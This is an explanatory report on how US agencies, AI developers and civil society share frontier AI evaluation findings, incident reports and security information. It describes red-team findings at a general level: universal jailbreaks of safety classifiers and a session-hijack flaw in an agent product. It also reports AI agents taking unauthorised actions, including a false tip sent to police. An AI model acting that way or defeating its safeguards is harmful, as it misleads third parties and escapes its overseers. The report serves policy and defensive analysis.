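# Public-private information sharing on frontier AI: evaluation findings, incident response and the protection of models

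## Background: who holds which information about frontier AI

Public-private information sharing on frontier AI is the exchange of safety and security information among the companies that build the most capable AI models, government agencies, outside researchers and civil society groups. It covers test results, warnings about people who try to steal or misuse models, and accounts of failures. In the United States, the practice began to take shape in 2023, when the Biden administration created an institute to test AI models and four developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose mandate includes setting up secure channels for sharing this information.

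Governments need channels for getting information from AI companies because they did not build the technology themselves. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where government laboratories such as Los Alamos led, and with the early internet, which grew out of military research. Private companies have dominated AI since deep learning took hold. By the report's figures, the United States housed about three quarters of the world's computing power, and private firms owned almost 94 per cent of that. A government that wants to know what the newest models can do has to ask the companies that make them or get access to test them.

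### Models, weights, evaluations and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training tasks and examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model, so they have logs of what customers do with it. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and modify, and have no such logs of how people use those copies.

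An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers might give a model a piece of software and see whether it finds a way to break in. Performance increasingly depends on the scaffolding, the software and instructions around the model, according to a 2026 study of the US testing centre's budget by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Testers must therefore experiment to find the model's upper limit. They must also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. An official who receives a score without these details cannot tell how much weight to put on it.

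An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that it uses to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) cited an agent that had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, gave the AP the example of booking a flight, where a tester who checks only whether the booking exists will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

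### Who knows what

Developers know the most about capabilities. They see a model months before the public does, hold the logs of its use, and are the first to learn when one of their agents breaks its limits. Competition gives them reason to keep much of this secret. IFP described briefings to policymakers as infrequent, high-level and sanitised, and said that the information that does become public circulates mainly among experts. But developers do not know everything about their own systems. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, reported in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements after Britain's AI Security Institute and NIST's own testing centre, CAISI, examined their systems.

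Intelligence agencies know which foreign intelligence services and criminal groups are interested in AI companies, what they are after and how they work. Egan and colleagues argued that private firms lack both this national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks in the national interest. Much of what the agencies know is secret, which limits whom they can warn and in how much detail.

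The operators of power grids, waterworks, hospitals and banks know their own weak points, such as outdated software and postponed repairs, and what normal activity on their networks looks like. They may be the first to notice an attack carried out with AI but be unable to tell that AI was used. Many also have little money for defence, as the White House acknowledged in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July.

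Outside researchers and civil society groups run independent tests and provide evidence of harms that security officials do not usually look for, such as harms to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Their weakness is that they depend on developers for access. Developers have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, but they can restrict what those firms see or end the arrangement, as the Associated Press noted.

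Information is also spread unevenly within the government. According to IFP, weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model markedly better at autonomous cyberattacks than earlier ones, the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Meanwhile, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Some information is missing altogether. For example, IFP reports that no one had the resources to find out whether the AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit.

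A hypothetical case shows how a danger can go unnoticed when several parties each hold part of the information. A developer finds in testing that its new model can write working attack code for an old make of pump controller. The testers have never heard of the make and record the finding as minor. An intelligence agency knows that a foreign group has been collecting manuals for that controller, but its analysts believe the group has no programmers good enough to use them. A water company runs forty of the controllers, cannot replace them before spring, and has told nobody. A university researcher has found a prompt that stops the model from refusing requests and has sent it to the developer's general inbox, where nobody has read it.

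The group has a target, a tool and a way round the safeguards. Nobody has hidden an emergency, because each of the four parties has seen only a fact that looks unimportant alone. A rule that everyone must pass on "serious dangers" would not have helped. Someone would have had to collect and compare facts that did not yet look serious, and the four parties would have needed a reason to trust that person with them.

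### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum presented *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. The slides distinguish three activities that people often conflate in policy debates.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
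| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Two-way or many-way | One-way, usually from industry to an authority | Two-way or many-way |
| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the pump controller case, sharing could have brought the four facts together before anyone attacked. Reporting would begin only after an attack, and only if the law counted it as an incident. The developer would then have a set number of days to notify an authority. Response would mean the water company switching its pumps to manual control while the developer closed the attackers' accounts.

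The Forum sorts the information its members share into vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards). A threat is an attempt to gain access to a model or tamper with it. A capability of concern is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

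The Forum also warned lawmakers in its slides that a sharing scheme should not accidentally trigger a reporting duty, since a company that fears this will stop mentioning half-confirmed problems. It added that reporting deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, and that a duty to report does not replace the ability to respond. The last point is hard to dispute, because an office with no engineers cannot act on the notices it receives. The first two deserve more caution, because both would ease reporting duties that fall on the Forum's founders, among other companies. An authority may prefer a rough notice on the second day to a polished one on the thirtieth. Companies could also avoid reporting a problem by labelling its disclosure as "sharing".

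### The American bodies and their three tasks

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards, most of them voluntary. CAISI, a centre within NIST, tests advanced AI models. The NIST AI Consortium brings companies, universities and other organisations into the work on measurement, and had grown to about 280 members according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) oversees the protection of critical infrastructure, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, warns operators and helps them respond to attacks. In the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy coordinates policy on research and technology, and the Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates policy on cybersecurity. The intelligence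 community, under the Director of National Intelligence, gathers information on foreign AI projects and on the people who attack American ones.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. The mandate included no power to compel a company to hand over a model or a test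 result.

Seven weeks later the White House published the AI Action Plan. Among its many recommendations, in the text that AGORA reproduces, are three tasks that bear directly on the flow of information:

- DHS, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, is to establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which critical infrastructure sectors exchange information on AI security threats.
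- NIST, including CAISI, is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that AI has a place in the standards, response frameworks and best practices of incident response teams, and in their technical equipment, down to the "fly-away kits" that a team carries to the site of an attack.
- The Defense Department, DHS, CAISI and the intelligence agencies are to collaborate with leading American developers so that these can protect their AI innovations from hackers, disloyal insiders and other security risks.

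The plan's recommendations do not bind the agencies it names. IFP put CAISI's funds for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out everything the plan assigned it. IFP expected that with $26 million CAISI could run basic evaluations but could not bring AI into industry's incident response standards or actively protect developers' intellectual property, and would contribute little to the AI-ISAC. IFP was arguing for a larger budget, and its figures are rough, based on conversations with evaluation organisations and a comparison with Britain's institute. But it is plausible that those three tasks would suffer before basic evaluations, because testing a model needs CAISI's own staff, while the three tasks also need people to deal continually with other agencies and companies.

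### "Super intelligence" and CAISSI

President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order does not require them to change older documents. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, until the president or Congress adopts another definition.

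That definition is broad. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises it as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Software that forecasts parcel deliveries would therefore count as "super intelligence" in a federal document. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far surpasses human abilities.

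By 12 October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties hardly changed. The list on NIST's CAISSI page repeats Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff".

Control over the centre was shifting more than its duties. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. One director had left within days of being hired in April, and his successor had resigned some months later. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the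 centre's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money from the move. Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold its findings to suit the AI industry.

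## How a government body brings developers, agencies and civil society together

CAISI, NIST's AI centre, cannot compel anyone to cooperate, so much of its influence depends on whom it can persuade to take part in joint work. A government body in this position has to decide whom to invite, on what legal footing they take part, what they contribute, what they must keep confidential, what document the work produces and who has to act on it. NIST and CAISI have used a standing consortium, an open workshop and a closed taskforce of government agencies.

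| | NIST AI Consortium | Workshop of 14 May 2026 | TRAINS Taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Organisations that NIST has screened | Industry, officials, academics, civil society | Federal agencies |
| Basis | A research contract with NIST | A public invitation | A presidential memorandum on AI and national security |
| Contribution | Expertise, data, models, premises | Talks and discussion | Experts, technical infrastructure |
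| Product | Draft standards, templates, taxonomies | A summary report with NIST's plans | Tests, joint risk assessments, exercises |
| Visible to outsiders | What NIST publishes | Agenda, slides, summary report | Purpose and founding members |

### The consortium

The consortium, originally called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, dates from November 2023, when NIST asked organisations in the Federal Register (2023) to contribute expertise, products, data or models towards "safe and trustworthy" AI. Its members include state and local governments, non-profits and companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

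NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and revised the scope of its research (NIST, 2026). NIST said the consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI technology. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. A non-profit that had joined to work on safety therefore had to agree to a programme that also promotes the industry's products.

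Members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, any organisation with something to contribute can apply, including foreign ones, but private individuals cannot. NIST screens applicants and accepts those with complete applications in the order they apply. Joining is free (PolicyRisk, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, 2026), but members are expected to supply labour and materials. The expertise NIST lists as useful includes security vulnerabilities, psychometrics and economic analysis. Applicants must leave trade secrets out of their letters because NIST will not treat the contents as proprietary.

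Each member's contract must name every employee who takes part, even those who only help informally. The contract also contains a short approved description of the consortium, and members may say nothing further about the consortium in public, though they may repost NIST's own announcements. In July 2026, NIST told members that they must send it the draft of any opinion article for clearance, which presumably means articles about the consortium, not everything a member publishes. Even so, the rule restricts advocacy groups more than companies, because advocacy groups often rely on publicity, while a company can press its case in a private meeting. NIST gives the complete list of the consortium's activities only to members.

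In May 2026 NIST announced six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI systems that NIST then submits to private standards bodies. Another designs templates for documenting data sets and models. A third, which NIST restarted from the old consortium, compares ways of evaluating chemical and biological risks. A fourth works on evaluation methods, and a fifth on tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. The sixth works with IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, on flaws in the language models analysts might use. Separate groups may do research related to national security. PolicyRisk reports that NIST alone chooses their members, under additional security requirements.

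The consortium's members also helped NIST classify the tools that AI agents use. In one table, NIST sorts agents by whether they can only read or also change things, and by whether they work in a trusted environment. A coding agent in a trusted repository and an agent that operates a whole computer can both make changes, but the first works in a place its operator controls, while the second is exposed to material from strangers. Developers and their customers can use the table to describe an agent's access in the same terms, but its use is voluntary.

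Task Group 8, which covers agents' capabilities and how to monitor and contain them, was not among the six groups announced in May. According to MeriTalk, NIST wrote in Internal Report 8621, on the May workshop, of convening the group so that organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents could discuss incident response. The group was evidently already at work in some form, since ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that its members had given feedback on ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation, which the three agencies published in October 2026. Under the consortium's publicity rules, those members may not say publicly which changes they asked for.

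### The closed taskforce

In November 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, formed and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

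The members share experts and technical infrastructure, and they jointly develop tests, assess risks and hold red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Such a group has a good reason to be closed to outsiders, because a tester has to know what useful advice on building a nuclear weapon would be to judge whether a model gives it, and much of that knowledge is secret.

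In the pump controller case, the taskforce could bring together the officials who test models and an intelligence agency that knows about the foreign group. The water company and the university researcher would not be members. The company would have to tell one of the agencies that it could not replace its controllers before spring, because they would not otherwise find out.

Egan and colleagues recommend making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks across the government, and creating a working group on AI and national security under the White House's science office and the National Security Council. The working group would report regularly to Congress, so at least someone outside the executive branch would know what the agencies had found. When NIST announced TRAINS, it did not promise public reports.

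### The workshop of 14 May 2026

NIST held a workshop on AI incident management in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and invited AI developers, service providers, incident responders, critical infrastructure operators, academics, security professionals and officials. More than 400 participants came from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

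NIST's published list of speakers and panellists has 18 names. Five worked for companies: Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Hugging Face and Zenity. Two represented associations with close ties to industry, the Frontier Model Forum and the Cloud Security Alliance. Four were officials, three from NIST and one from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Two came from universities. The other five belonged to non-profits, not all of them civil society groups in the usual sense. Two were from MITRE, which runs research centres for the government, and one was from IQT, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies. The AI Incident Database and Partnership on AI had one each. Nobody on the list came from a power company, waterworks, hospital, bank, consumer group or civil rights group.

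Participants who were not on the programme had their main chance to contribute in the breakout sessions near the end of the day. These lasted an hour, which is little time for 400 people. Two groups discussed attacks on AI systems, and two discussed misuse and malfunction.

#### What the speakers disagreed about

Raunak and Cihon (2026) opened the day by asking, in *AI Incident Management*, whether NIST's existing guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, was sufficient for AI. The guide was written for cybersecurity in general and covers preparation, detection, containment and recovery. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services thought the same planning cycle would work if responders applied it to new assets such as models and training data. James Perry of CrowdStrike was less confident. In the abstract printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, he argued that traditional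 methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which leaves short-lived traces and often keeps no logs.

Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity took a position between them, proposing to keep the cycle but fix one weak point in each phase. In the containment phase, for example, responders usually cut an infected machine off from the network. But an agent may hold permissions on many connected services and can keep acting through them, so responders have to withdraw those permissions too.

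NIST's report comes close to Lambros's position. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, NIST wrote that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. It plans to update the existing guide rather than start again. According to ExecutiveGov, the report also recommends monitoring an agent's reasoning and containing the agent based on its permissions, both of which appear in Lambros's abstract. Other participants may have made the same points, but the overlap suggests that a single speaker with a concrete proposal can influence a federal report.

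Speakers also disagreed about how to classify misuse. Raunak and Cihon had divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm resulting from AI's use or failure, and had put misuse in the second group. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, questioned that division. In *AI Incident Database*, he counts it as a security incident when a provider's model fulfils a request it is supposed to refuse. If someone tricks a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, this is misuse under NIST's scheme, but under McGregor's it is also a security failure that the provider's security team should handle. NIST has kept its division in its plans for the new guide.

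The dispute over disclosure was more political. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared the documentation of AI incidents with that in aviation and cybersecurity. She found that investigators of AI incidents often depend on second-hand accounts and have too little information about the systems themselves. Her recommendations, as listed in the abstract NIST published, include a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, presented the Forum's case for keeping sharing, reporting and response separate. The two positions are compatible, since a country can have both a compulsory database and a voluntary exchange. But neither MeriTalk nor ExecutiveGov mentions a compulsory database in its account of NIST's report, though ExecutiveGov does mention common reporting formats and mechanisms for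 sharing information. NIST mostly writes voluntary standards, so it could not have made disclosure mandatory itself, but it could have passed the proposal on to Congress.

Participants also recognised that investigators need records of prompts, outputs and tool use, and that these records may contain customers' secrets. A company that buys an AI system through a reseller may find during an incident that someone else holds the records. Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, a duty to notify customers of incidents and a commitment to preserve evidence. The report does not require companies to write such contracts. NIST assigned itself most of the follow-up work but set no deadlines.

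### The planned community of interest

One of those plans is a community of interest on incident management. MeriTalk describes it as a forum where participants would identify new problems, exchange lessons and inform NIST's future publications through workshops, discussions and tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary incident and decide what each would do. Egan and colleagues had recommended regular tabletop exercises with government, companies and non-profits.

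NIST already runs a similar community for its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of adopting AI. It published a preliminary draft in December 2025, held a workshop in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) sets out the topics for the next round of working sessions, in spring 2026. Participants therefore have several chances to influence the profile before it is final. But reviewing so many comments takes a lot of work, and organisations with paid policy staff find it easier to attend every round.

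Organisations can also answer a public request for information in writing. In March 2026 NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on the security of AI agents, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). NIST had asked about outside attacks and about agents that cause harm without an attacker, for example by pursuing the wrong objective. An organisation that files a comment does not have to sign a research contract or travel to Maryland. However, NIST does not discuss the comment with the organisation and does not have to adopt its proposals.

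### Civil society and the charge of industry dominance

Critics of such bodies argue that member companies end up writing advice for themselves. Defenders usually reply that nobody else has the necessary information. Egan and colleagues observe that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. ExecutiveGov, citing NIST's report, adds that providers and vendors may control the technical records and the means to repair a system.

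The workshop's programme offers limited support for the charge. Company employees were a minority of the speakers, and two of the people who challenged the existing approach to incidents, McGregor and Turri, came from a non-profit and a university. But the groups most likely to be harmed by an incident were among those missing from the programme.

Task Group 8 is a harder case for NIST because it is meant for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, and its members commented on practices written mainly for such organisations. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argued that the practices neglect the agents' victims. He wrote that four developers had disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and that about half of the incidents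 had reached an outside party. He found no victim that was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His company sells security services and could profit from guidance for potential victims, but his point about the intended readers still holds.

His article also weakens the argument that only the developers have the data. When an agent breaks into another organisation's system, that organisation's logs record what it did there, and the agent cannot easily alter them if they are kept out of its reach. By his account, the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The police did not know that an AI agent had written the tip, and Anthropic had the agent's records but had not noticed what it had done. The developers' knowledge is a reason to include them, but it does not justify leaving out the organisations their agents affect.

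It is unclear how much the companies changed in the October practices. The NSA and CISA helped write the practices, which include notifying the government, a step that companies acting only in their own interest might have resisted. NIST could largely settle this by publishing the task group's comments with any trade secrets removed.

The choice of host also affects what a meeting discusses. The Future Society, a non-profit, summarised its own gathering in *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Some of the report's headings, such as those on unclear definitions and late detection, would fit NIST's report. Others are blunter, describing response capacity that "exists on paper only" and an enforcement architecture that is largely absent. A civil society group can put enforcement at the centre of a meeting more easily than a standards institute that depends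 on companies' goodwill, but it cannot revise a federal guide.

### What the centre can afford

Bringing these groups together takes staff time before and after each meeting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists several such tasks from the AI Action Plan, including holding meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations, bringing stakeholders together in several specific fields, and the consortium. IFP thought that a CAISI with $26 million a year could hold the twice-yearly meetings, keep a small team for international standards bodies and provide a point of contact for companies' joint research.

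In its $84 million version, IFP set aside $10.2 million for distributing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry. At IFP's estimate of about $350,000 per employee, including overheads, that would pay for around 29 people. The centre's whole budget for fiscal year 2026 would pay for about 43 if it spent nothing on computing power. A third of that budget came from a loan that covered only 2025 and 2026. The president's request for 2027 was $27 million, close to IFP's figure for the limited version, but officials prepared it before Anthropic released Claude Mythos.

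As a share of its government's budget, Britain spends far more on its AI Security Institute than the United States spends on its equivalent. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share, but asked for only a tenth of that. The comparison exaggerates the practical gap, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a larger country.

IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for some of NIST's work, including fellowships and industry partnerships. The foundation could raise money faster than Congress appropriates it. But it would also let AI companies help fund the centre that tests their models, so it would need rules to keep donors from choosing which meetings take place and who attends.

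## How evaluation findings pass between testers, developers and government

An evaluation finding usually begins with a few testers who have access to an unreleased model. They must tell the developer, the developer must fix the problem, someone must check the fix, and all of them must agree on what to make public. In the United States, these steps depend mostly on voluntary agreements between CAISI and the companies whose models it tests.

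### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements, announced in August 2024 according to MeriTalk, gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

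On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do research with the developers. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Tests can take place in classified environments, where officials can work with secret information about weapons or attacks.

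Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed. If an ordinary model refuses a tester's request for attack code, the tester learns little about whether the model could have written it. That ability matters because someone may later defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. A full evaluation therefore needs the version without safeguards to measure how dangerous the model's abilities are, as well as the finished product to measure how well the safeguards work.

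By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break the figure down by developer or say how many evaluations led to a fix, so it measures the centre's activity more than its effect. Its announcement also mentions no minimum period of access, no deadline for fixing a problem and no right for CAISI to publish a result against a developer's wishes. It describes product improvements as voluntary.

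The agreements cover only the developer and the government, so the water company in the pump controller case would learn of a finding only if an official decided to contact it.

### The joint tests of 2025

The best-documented example of a finding that led to a fix is from 2025, when CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the work had identified security issues and improved the measurement of AI security, but left it to the companies to describe the weaknesses. They did so in blog posts that September.

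OpenAI reported that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer session the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The demonstrated attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of receiving the report.

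The British institute concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. Anthropic gave both institutes early access to the classifiers guarding its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. A classifier is a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. The testers found several ways around them, including a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually but had to restructure part of its safeguards to fix another.

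The one-day repair is a poor guide to how long repairs usually take. The vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent resembled ordinary software flaws, which an engineer can find in the code and correct. A jailbreak exploits the way a model or classifier has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a change that stops one jailbreak can miss similar ones or block legitimate users. Someone then has to retest the new version, preferably the people who defeated the old one. Accounts of how quickly and how well the companies made these repairs also come mainly from the companies themselves.

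### What the two institutes publish

In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with results for each area they had tested. Their practice then diverged. In December 2025 the British institute published a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models but largely avoided naming them. CAISI published a detailed comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, but in the joint tests of 2025 it left American developers to publish most of the detail about weaknesses in their own systems. CAISI later stopped publishing its research altogether.

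Pooled results let the public follow trends without giving attackers instructions or embarrassing a developer that cooperated voluntarily, but they don't show a hospital choosing between two models which one did badly. Under the American practice, a developer describes its own test results and can choose which ones to mention. A short public notice for each test, stating the model, the subjects covered and whether the developer had fixed what the testers found, would avoid both problems without revealing any method of attack.

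### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

Telling the developer is enough when a flaw is in the developer's software, but not when a model can write attack code for pumps, because the developer cannot repair the pumps. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to warn the people who can make such repairs.

The paper takes its definition of a dual-use capability from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which describes a high level of performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Many such capabilities also have defensive uses, which is one reason the paper favors telling defenders about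 them early.

The proposal has three roles:

1. A *finder*, such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers the capability and reports it. Some finders would have a legal duty to report and others would do so voluntarily.
2. A *coordinator*, a government office designated by Congress, receives the reports and picks out the noteworthy ones.
3. The *defenders* receive those reports, analyse them and respond. They are working groups of agencies, each with a lead agency, along with companies that are in a position to act.

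The public would hear last, to give defenders as much time as possible. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the idea from coordinated vulnerability disclosure in cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing.

What defenders could do depends on the capability. Government agencies could assess the impact and repair weak points in society's defences. Developers could reduce the immediate risk in their own models, and companies that rent out computing power could tighten security and keep records. In one of the paper's two worked examples, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and the developer use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves an open-source biological design tool so that it gives real help in designing pathogens.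 The tool can hardly be withdrawn because anyone can copy it, so governments follow progress in the field and develop countermeasures over time.

The weak point of the scheme is deciding what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained independently that existing definitions were too vague. A company that fears penalties for failing to report may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, a problem O'Brien and colleagues compare to the flood of reports at CyberTipline, the American hotline for child sexual abuse material. A company unsure whether the law protects its report may not report at all. They therefore wanted NIST or a non-governmental body to lead work on a common language for sorting reports by urgency. The coordinator would also hold a list of unresolved dangers that foreign intelligence services would want to obtain.

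The United States has adopted parts of this plan but not its core, a single office that receives reports on every kind of dangerous capability and decides whom to warn. TRAINS brings together many of the agencies that would serve as defenders, and the June 2026 executive order created a group to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. The plan also called for strengthening the existing reporting duty, which came from Biden's executive order, but the Trump administration revoked that order on its first day, as Mondaq notes. Two years after the original paper, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) listed several current proposals for stronger channels between government and industry, including one for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

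### Testing terms in the order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It was a scaled-back version of a draft he had been due to sign on 21 May, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. He rejected that draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. BGR considered the final order a workable starting point.

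Section 3 of the Executive Office of the President's order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

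The second was a voluntary framework that developers could use in three ways:

- They could ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model.
- They could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
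- They could work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30-day period is a maximum, and it ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The partners' early access resembles the head start that O'Brien and colleagues wanted for defenders, but it applies only to cyber capabilities. Dangerous knowledge of biology would not make a model a covered frontier model. Hersman warned that the next crisis could well be biological, and that government and industry have no established way to share information about such risks.

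The order also shifted influence within the government. CAISI had been industry's main point of contact for testing, but the order gave the decision on a model's status to the head of an intelligence agency and gave the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, only a consulting role. The order ruled out reading Section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used different legal powers to require licences for two models.

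### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. None of them had found a universal jailbreak.

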